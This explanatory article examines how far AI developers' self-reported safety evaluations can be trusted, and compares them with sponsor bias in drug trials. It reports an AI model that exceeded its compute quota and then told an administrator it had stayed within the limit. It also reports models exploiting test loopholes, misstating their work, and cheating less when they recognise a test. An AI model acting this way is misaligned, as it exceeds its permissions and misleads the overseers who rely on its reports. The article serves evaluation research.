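# Developer-built test sets and the credibility of self-reported AI safety results

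## What are developer-built safety tests, and what does the public see of them?

Before releasing large AI models, the companies that build them test for dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether it fails to refuse requests it should refuse. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write most of their safety evaluations themselves, run them on their own models, mark the answers and publish the results in a system card, a long document released with the model. Most of what the public knows about a new model's safety is therefore self-reported.

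A developer knows its model better than anyone else does, and it also makes money by selling that model. How far readers should trust its test results depends on who made which choices during testing, so this section first explains how a test works.

### From test item to decision

An evaluation starts with a test set of individual questions or tasks, called items. Testers give the items to one version of the model under chosen conditions. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether each answer passes, and the score is the share that pass. For the most serious dangers, the developer then compares the results with a threshold, the level at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Finally, the developer makes a decision about releasing the model.

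OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports a test of whether o4-mini refused requests for extremist propaganda. OpenAI gave the model 30 prompts, and an automatic grader checked its answers against OpenAI's content policy. The model correctly refused 28, for a score of 0.93. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 79% to 98%, so the gap between o4-mini and the larger o3, which scored 1, could easily be due to chance. OpenAI mentioned the number of prompts only in a note explaining the low score, and gave no count for the other categories in the same table. For dangerous abilities, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed a separate set of results and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold.

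A test result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. For a plain question, this may involve only the wording. Current models use tools and work through long tasks, so much also depends on the harness, the software that supplies tools, keeps track of progress and retries failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute raised the model's budget on a simulated computer network from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. Grading can change a result as much. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about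 6 hours after reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a loophole in the task or its scoring.

### Abilities, behaviour and safeguards

What counts as a good score depends on the kind of test. Tests of dangerous ability measure what a model could do if someone set it to the task. A high score is bad news, and the model looks safer than it is if testers don't try hard. Tests of harmful behaviour measure what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies about a mistake. Safeguard tests measure how well protections hold under attack, including the model's own training to refuse and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A high score on a safeguard test is good news, but weak attacks make the model look safer than it is.

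The o3 card includes tests of ability and tests of behaviour, the two kinds that people most often confuse. Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, told o3 to sabotage another AI system and found that it could. OpenAI noted that this measured the model's ability to sabotage, not its inclination, because it had been told to do so. In a different Apollo test, a model was given 100 credits of computing power and told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. This test showed behaviour, although Apollo had pushed the model firmly towards its goal.

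Methods for testing behaviour are the least settled. In its playbook, OpenAI explains how to test abilities, safeguards and differences between models, but it addresses behaviour only in a footnote, where it acknowledges that more work is needed.

### One claim, followed through

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* with the model on September 3, 2026. The card lists as a headline finding that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's training to refuse. OpenAI bases the claim on several tests. The simplest runs a fixed set of jailbreaks on each model. OpenAI made every choice in the table below.

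| Step | OpenAI's choice | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Attacker models wrote prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity | A description; the prompts are private |
| Model | Astra without the classifiers that guard the product | The description; a customer meets the model with its safeguards on |
| Elicitation | Fixed prompts, with no attacker adapting to the answers | The method, but not how hard the attackers tried |
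| Grader | A refusal to give unsafe help counts as a pass | The rule, but not who or what applied it |
| Score | Share of attacks refused, with 95% confidence intervals | The figures, but not the answers behind them |
| Threshold | No stated pass mark | Nothing |
| Decision | Release, with stronger protections against cyber misuse | The outcome, but not the deliberation |

OpenAI instructed the attacker models to break earlier GPT models, so the older models' lower scores are "expected", as the company writes, and do not reflect how they perform in ordinary use. The test was therefore aimed at models like Sol. It also partly resembled the training of Astra, which had trained against automated attackers. Both facts widen the gap between the two models' scores. To reduce the overlap with training, OpenAI took half the prompts from a held-out attacker that had produced no training data. But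 this attacker had the same instruction to target earlier models, so using it does not correct for the choice of target. The confidence intervals do not correct for it either, because they cover only random variation in which prompts were drawn, not the choice of attackers.

The fixed test therefore shows that attacks designed for earlier models mostly fail against Astra. A second test in the card comes closer to measuring whether attacks designed for Astra also fail. Its attackers hold a conversation with the model, read its replies and change tactics, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the attackers in training. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it withstands all *n*. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in this test too, and this result supports the headline better than the fixed test's does.

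How much protection a score represents depends heavily on how many times an attacker can try. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the model. The card's rate of successful defence against it on OpenAI's internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts failures by a factor of about 18. As a rough estimate that treats attempts as independent, which real ones are not, an attacker with 100 tries would get through at least once about 98% of the time at the old rate and about 19% of the time at the new one.

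Testing Astra without its classifiers is a defensible choice, and OpenAI states that the result covers only one layer of protection. But it means that readers cannot tell from a model's name which version and safeguards were tested. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells a single underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos goes to approved organisations. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of Astra with its classifiers off rarely refused requests in a test on evading biosecurity screening, while an updated variant refused all of them.

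The jailbreak test has no threshold of its own because OpenAI's thresholds concern abilities. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI does not assign that label based on a single number. In an earlier post about a possible shift in cyber capabilities, it wrote that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI therefore added protections to Astra and, as it announced before the launch, limited access to the most advanced cyber functions, at first to a group of testers. A company that releases a model with such abilities is relying on its safeguards, so it matters a good deal whether the robustness claim is accurate.

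### Who designs, runs, grades and publishes

Every published result requires someone to design the test, run it, grade the answers and decide what to publish. OpenAI did all four in the fixed jailbreak test, but different organizations can share the work. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI supplied the harmful requests and the institute's experts devised the attack, which got past the safeguards on every request. METR ran its own tests on o3 and published its own report, and the o3 system card includes OpenAI's summary of that report.

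Some developer-built tests have answers that were determined by experiment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026. The company designed the test, but the lab results had already fixed the right answers, which leaves a grader little room for judgement, whereas there is plenty when deciding if a reply gave meaningful help to a criminal.

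In the first month after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had misconfigured, expanded its account of what the alignment tests cannot show, and removed a comparison plot "to reduce confusion". Readers can learn of these changes from a public change log, but not what the removed plot contained. OpenAI also dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them, scoring so near the top that the tests no longer distinguished between models. Saturation is a sensible reason to retire a test, but dropping these tests ends a series of scores that outsiders could follow from one model to the next. OpenAI also cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

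### Reasons to keep items private

Developers most often withhold a test set to prevent contamination. If items or their answers get into a model's training data, or if the model can look them up during the test, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks for this reason. But withholding the test also keeps readers from finding bad items, such as questions with a wrong answer key or tasks that are impossible because a file is missing. OpenAI says such faults are common enough to treat as a standard risk. The developer can still train on prompts very similar to those in the test without publishing either, and readers have to rely on it not to.

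Hazardous content is a stronger reason to withhold test items. A list of jailbreaks that work, or of detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, would help people who want to cause harm. But without seeing the items, readers cannot tell whether a "biological" prompt asked for something dangerous or for something in any textbook, so they can learn little from a refusal rate.

Trade secrecy mostly protects the company, because attacker models and harnesses cost money to build and rivals would copy them. Withholding them leaves readers without the means to repeat the test or judge how hard the developer tried, which is much of what they need for both ability and safeguard tests. User privacy can also be a reason to withhold material, since OpenAI builds some of its test sets from conversations representative of difficult cases in real use.

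Developers also leave out details that none of these reasons covers. They could report the number of items, the identity of the grader and how often an automatic grader agrees with human experts without revealing any item. In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report the system they tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and their checks for distorted results, subject to security and confidentiality. OpenAI's account of the fixed jailbreak test in its own card only partly meets that standard, because it is clear about the system but gives no information about the grader.

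### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer names the dangers it tests for, sets thresholds, and states what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and OpenAI describes it as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning its response. It applies to successive models.

A system card presents the evidence for a particular release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that bear on each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This distinction is useful because a worrying result in the second group need not change any decision. The developer also applies its framework in the card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the verdicts that both models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and that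 only Astra is High for AI self-improvement.

Developers publish risk reports periodically. In each report, the developer argues from test results, safeguards and experience with its models to a conclusion about how dangerous the models are. A reader can check a score in a system card for consistency, but has to assess a risk report premise by premise. The documents overlap in practice. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the sections of Anthropic's system card for those models, which include both evaluations under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a "delta" describing what has changed in alignment risk.

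### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an index by researchers at Stanford and other universities, and the closest thing to an industry-wide measure of disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 points to 40, which *Stanford AI Index 2026* (FoxxeLabs, 2026) repeats as a 31% drop.

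Some of that drop comes from changes to the index itself. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on themselves, while the team compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

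The index is at best an indirect guide to safety tests. Its total score also covers matters such as training data and computing power, so a company could describe its evaluations well and still score badly. It is also dated, since the models in it include o3 and Claude 4, which are several releases behind Astra and Fable 5.2. The average score of 40 does suggest that openness is not the industry norm, and that OpenAI chose to include the detail in the Astra card and could reverse that choice. Some disclosure is also moving out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) says that developers increasingly report privately under voluntary commitments and recent laws, though it covers the effects of models in use and not the tests before release.

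## How can accurate reporting still make a model look safer than it is?

A developer can publish only accurate figures and still make its model look safer than it is. The developer decides what to ask, which version of the model to test, how hard to try to elicit unsafe behavior, and which results to publish, and each decision can affect the reported score. Even a team acting in good faith may skew the results if it expects its model to be safe, for example by rechecking worrying results several times but accepting reassuring ones immediately.

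### Where the effort goes

Developers use similar tests to sell models and to reassure people about them, but these two uses create opposite incentives. A low score on an ability benchmark, such as a public test of programming, makes a model harder to sell, so the team has every reason to supply good tools, allow many attempts and fix any bug that lowers the score. On a test of dangerous ability, a low score is reassuring, and the same efforts make the result look worse. Someone will probably find a bug that stops the model from finishing a programming task, but a similar bug in a hacking task can go unnoticed because it produces the low score everyone hoped for.

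Developers don't always gain from low scores on dangerous abilities. A company that sells security tools profits from a high hacking score, and developers need accurate results to protect themselves. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity even though it then had to restrict part of the product. The incentive to score low is therefore a reason to check how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's abilities, but it doesn't prove that the developer held back.

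### Choices that move the score

Suppose a model refuses 99.5% of blatant requests for harmful help and 90% of requests disguised as homework or fiction. A test set with nine blatant requests for every disguised one gives a failure rate of about 1.5%, while an even mix gives more than 5%. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees neither the requests nor a breakdown by type cannot tell which mix produced the score. Tests of dangerous ability can also make a model look safer than it is if the items are too hard or depend on a tool the model doesn't have.

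Test items can also be too narrow. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, pointed out that Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro for weapons-related dangers but shared results from only six multiple-choice tests. Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need in a laboratory.

A lenient grader is hard to spot because its overall accuracy can be high even when it misses a large share of the real failures. If 10 of 500 answers are real failures, and a grader catches 7 of them and makes no other errors, it agrees with a perfect expert on 497 answers, or 99.4%, but the measured failure rate is 1.4% instead of 2%. The share of real failures that the grader catches is a more useful figure.

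People reviewing a grader's verdicts can be lenient too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the LessWrong forum, peralice (2026) described running Anthropic's Fable 5.2 through tasks that offer a chance to cheat. The grader marked some attempts as cheating, and peralice at first thought these verdicts were wrong because of how the model described its work. When peralice looked more closely, it turned out that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code.

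Weak elicitation matters most in tests of dangerous ability. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, a test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the model would succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. It reasoned, in a passage Stein-Perlman quotes, that someone could probably improve a model with a 10% success rate to a much higher one. By 2025, the company gave its models a single attempt on AI research tasks. Google DeepMind originally did the same, but when it recalculated its one test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

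The 65% figure depends on the attempts being independent. If the 10% is an average over many tasks, the model may solve one task in ten every time and never solve the others, so extra attempts would add nothing. A criminal also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy when the goal is to get into a computer but much harder with a biological protocol that takes weeks to try. A developer could show whether extra attempts help by publishing the success rate for each task at one attempt and at ten.

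Which version of a model looks safer also depends on the test. If testers measure dangerous knowledge in a model trained to refuse, its refusals count as wrong answers and it appears to lack the knowledge. Anthropic avoided this problem in one test of Claude Opus 5.5 by using a variant with reduced safety training to measure the model's ability to run a covert influence campaign (*System Card*, 2026).

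Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report results both before and after they add safeguards. They lacked access to versions without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. Their models are now old, but the pattern shows what a single figure hides:

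| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if a report compares only their knowledge. Comparing only compliance makes o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although someone who got past o1's safeguards would have access to a more knowledgeable model.

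Published results may also describe an earlier version of a model. METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, but they date from September 23 and concern an early snapshot. A developer can keep training a model after such a test, which may make it more or less dangerous, so readers need to know what changed.

A threshold constrains a developer only if the developer sets it before seeing the score. A team that already knows its model scored 70% can find reasons to call that score either safe or dangerous. Outsiders can't distinguish a threshold set late from one set early but never published. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research, a research agent from 2025, scored 70% on professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI held that its models could not do well enough on these challenges to be dangerous, but Stein-Perlman noted that it didn't say what score would have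 changed its mind.

The same question came up in November 2026. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its threshold for help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked how high the estimate would have had to be to change it.

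### Lucky runs and clean runs

Developers also choose which results to publish, and luck alone gives them something to choose from. If a model's true failure rate is 2%, a test with 500 items has a standard error, the typical size of the luck in one run, of

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.0063, or 0.63 percentage points.

Suppose the developer runs the test five times with fresh items and publishes the lowest failure rate. On average, the lowest of five results falls about 1.16 standard errors below the true rate, which here gives about 1.3% instead of 2%. The model then appears to fail about a third less often than it does, even though the published result is accurate. A confidence interval helps somewhat. A run with six failures has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.6%, which still contains the true rate, so this mainly misleads readers who look only at the headline figure. Averaging all five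 runs would give a figure close to 2%, with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points.

Choosing among different tests works the same way, and developers have many to choose from. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, which deserves credit for sharing them, and used them to help assess the model's ability to do AI research. But suppose a developer ran 212 safety tests on a new model that was exactly as safe as the old one. If each comparison had a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, about five would show one, and a chart of only those five could persuade readers that the new model was safer.

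Economists have studied this problem in credit ratings. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how sellers reveal quality, describes theoretical work showing that published ratings can be biased even when every agency's estimate is unbiased, because sellers shop around among agencies and choose which ratings to disclose.

Readers can also make too much of a perfect score. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent trials without a failure. Zero failures in 300 trials is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. For 30 prompts, the size of OpenAI's extremist propaganda test for o4-mini, the limit is almost 10% even if the model never fails. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a developer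 would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the requests the model receives in use.

### How much is a reported pass worth?

The value of a pass depends on how often unsafe models also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of safe models pass a developer's test, and 60% of unsafe ones do because of easy items and weak elicitation. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, 95 safe and 60 unsafe ones would pass. A reader who started with even odds should then put the chance that a passing model is safe at 95/155, or 61%. If an audit exposes the weak tests and cuts the pass rate for unsafe models to 15%, that chance rises to 95/110, or 86%.

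Selective reporting has the opposite effect. The middle row below assumes that the developer publishes the better of two independent runs of its test.

| How the pass came about | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test, run once | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Developer's test, better of two runs | 99.75% | 84% | 54% |
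| Audited test, run once | 95% | 15% | 86% |

With the best of five runs, the figure falls to about 50%, and the pass is worthless as evidence.

A reported failure is much stronger evidence than a reported pass. In the unaudited test, 5 safe models and 40 unsafe ones fail, so a failure lowers the chance that a model is safe from 50% to 11%. Readers can therefore give more weight to a developer's bad news about its own model than to its good news, unless the developer gains from looking powerful.

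A reader's confidence after a test also depends on their confidence before it. Someone who was already 80% confident that the model was safe reaches 86% after an unaudited pass, so two people can read the same system card correctly and still disagree. Three independent passes at the unaudited rates would raise even odds to 80%. However, a developer's tests often share a team, a harness and a view of what danger looks like, so an unsafe model that passes one will probably pass the others, and three passes should raise confidence by less than if the tests were independent.

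### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers with private knowledge of their products will end up disclosing it, because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose five developers' models have failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and buyers know these rates but not which model has which. While no developer publishes, buyers assume each model has the average rate of 3%, so the developers at 1% and 2% gain by publishing. Buyers then assume an average of 4% for the remaining three, so the developer at 3% publishes. That leaves an average of 4.5%, so the developer at 4% publishes too, and buyers can correctly infer that the one model without a published result has a failure rate of 5%.

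Voluntary disclosure would make mandatory disclosure unnecessary only if buyers could verify what a seller discloses, which is difficult when an AI developer withholds the test set. Dranove and Jin list eight further assumptions, and safety testing violates several of them. Quality must lie on a single scale, but a model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at honesty. Disclosure must have no downside for the seller, but publishing dangerous test items does. Sellers must also know their own quality, but a developer may never have run a given test, so one that hides a bad result can pass for one that never tested.

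Buyers must also be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer left out.

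*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argues that unravelling can also fail when the seller does not know what its audience wants. Hacking ability seems to fit this case well. A high score may attract security companies and alarm regulators, and a low one may do the reverse, so a developer might reasonably prefer not to publish its score either way.

An omission is more suspicious when the innocent explanations for it are weak. Readers have good reason to be suspicious when a developer leaves out the number of test items or the identity of the grader, and less reason when it withholds a list of working jailbreaks.

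Readers should also be suspicious of partial disclosure. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's favourable lifetime costs. Even if the chart is accurate, the customer should ask why the salesman chose that comparison.

Requiring developers to publish all their test results could lead them to test less. When information is costly to gather, a duty to disclose it gives sellers a reason to gather less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish all the findings. An AI developer could likewise stop running the tests most likely to embarrass it, so a duty to publish works better alongside a duty to test.

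### When the model recognises the test

The model itself can also distort the result. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Its main measure is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The study shows what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted.

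Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Li and colleagues explain that a model may behave well because it expects a grade, or badly because it decides that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In an ability test, it may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links the effect to the kind of test the model believes it is in. Models are more likely to comply with a request when they take it for a test of ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

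There is some evidence that models look safer when they recognise a test of harmful behaviour. In a talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when awareness of the test was removed and decreased when it was added. When peralice added one sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a change as large as Fable 5.2's is unlikely to be chance.

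Anthropic measures how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its own tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. As a rough guide, if awareness had suppressed all misbehaviour in that 43%, and those transcripts were otherwise like the rest, the true rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.75 times the measured one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

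Outside testers face the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one third-party evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. They often have much less. METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1, with access to the model and its visible reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy think tank IAPS, names METR and Apollo among the evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

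## What does medicine show about studies paid for by the party that profits?

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, much as AI developers run most of the safety tests of their own models. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have compared company-funded trials with other trials to measure sponsor bias, the tendency of studies to favour the party that paid for them. There is no comparable evidence for AI testing, so these comparisons are the best available estimate of how much a financial interest can change published results.

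### How often do sponsored trials favour the sponsor?

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding, and it pools their results where possible. It reports each comparison as a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

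| Feature | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would too. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for this ratio and low for conclusions.

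The reviewers also checked whether sponsored trials were less well run, and found no difference in how trials randomised patients, hid upcoming assignments from staff, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard quality checks do not explain. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) lists ways this can happen. A company can choose a comparison drug, dose or measure that suits its product and still run the trial without fault.

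### Why a large odds ratio does not prove cause

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) looked at the 600 most cited trials of those years. Of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, 279 (92%) reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product, as did 85 (80%) of the 106 trials with both industry and other funding.

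The study reports this gap as an odds ratio of 2.9. The odds of a favourable conclusion were 279 to 24 in the first group, or about 11.6, and 85 to 21 in the second, or about 4.0. A favourable conclusion was only 1.15 times as likely in the first group (92% against 80%), not almost three times as likely. An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages when the outcome is very common in both groups.

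The comparison also can't show what independent trials would have found, because both groups had industry money. The two groups tested different things, too. Covid-19 trials made up 23% of the mixed group but 8% of the industry-only group, and they favoured the sponsor less often than other trials (79% against 90%). By a rough calculation, this difference accounts for less than 2 of the 12 percentage points between the groups. Other differences are harder to check. For example, a company might pay alone for the trials it feels surest about and share the cost of riskier ones. Siena and colleagues write that their results do not necessarily prove bias.

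### The same drugs under different sponsors

Perhaps companies just test drugs they already expect to work. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so companies have good reason to be selective. If companies picked drugs with a 64% chance of success and universities picked ones with a 50% chance, honest trials would produce almost exactly Cochrane's ratio.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same drugs that had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

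Three trials are too few to conclude much from, so Oostrom assembled 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its manufacturer, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to the placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship for paroxetine against placebo is the difference, 14 points.

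To combine many such pairs, Oostrom estimated an equation of this form:

efficacy = α + β × sponsored + controls + baseline for this drug in this pairing + error

Here "sponsored" is 1 if the drug's manufacturer or marketer had a financial link to the trial and 0 otherwise. Because each drug has its own baseline in each pairing, β reflects only differences between trials that compared the same two treatments. The estimated β was 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.27. Drugs in the sample had an average advantage of 0.35 over the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial, so the estimated sponsorship effect was about half the average advantage.

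The effect fell to about 0.15 when Oostrom used only trials published after the drugs' approval, and to 0.10 when larger trials were given more weight. It rose to 0.25 in pairings where companies sponsored every trial, as would be expected if rival sponsors bias the results in opposite directions.

Oostrom found that companies do test drugs that are more effective than the ones governments and academics test, and that companies test them against weaker competing drugs. But neither practice can explain the 0.17, because that figure comes from trials that compared the same pairs of drugs.

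Some of the effect comes from trials that companies never published. Adding the 77 unpublished trials in Oostrom's data cut the effect by 20%. Many more were probably missing, since the sample contained results for only 23% of the relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. The effect would fall by about 50% if each unpublished trial in the data stood for four, and by about 90% if the whole sample was only a quarter of all trials and the missing ones resembled the unpublished ones. These two higher estimates depend on assumptions about trials that Oostrom could not see.

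Differences in trial design that Oostrom could measure, such as dose, trial length and patients' age, explained about 4% of the effect. But the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal.

### How every company's drug can win

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. Two physicians read 30 abstracts of company-funded trials, with drug names and doses hidden, and judged which drug each abstract favoured. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid.

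Good drug selection can't explain that pattern, because two drugs can't each be better than the other overall. But each can be better on a particular measure or at a particular dose. Heres and colleagues found many choices that could have biased the results.

Dose was the clearest example of how a trial's design could favor the sponsor's drug. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working better. The drug's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Rival companies often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded the 20 mg dose that Heres and colleagues considered most effective. The dosing schedule also matters, because doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone gradually but can start olanzapine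 at full strength, which gives olanzapine an advantage in a short trial.

A company can also bias a trial against the comparison drug through its choice of patients. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs reached trials, so some patients would already have tried it without success. Including those patients puts risperidone at a disadvantage, and reports seldom made clear whether the researchers had excluded them.

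A company can almost settle a trial's result in advance by choosing what to measure. If its drug is known to cause little weight gain, it will do well in a trial that compares weight gain with a drug known to cause a lot. Other trials aim only to show that a drug is not much worse than its competitor, and the company has to decide what "not much worse" means. In two trials, the threshold was just over 60% of the competitor's effect, which Heres and colleagues thought hardly acceptable.

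Reports also often described favourable results in detail but covered unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out. One abstract reported a significant difference in side effects that favoured the sponsor's drug, but mentioned the drug's own side effects without indicating whether they were significant.

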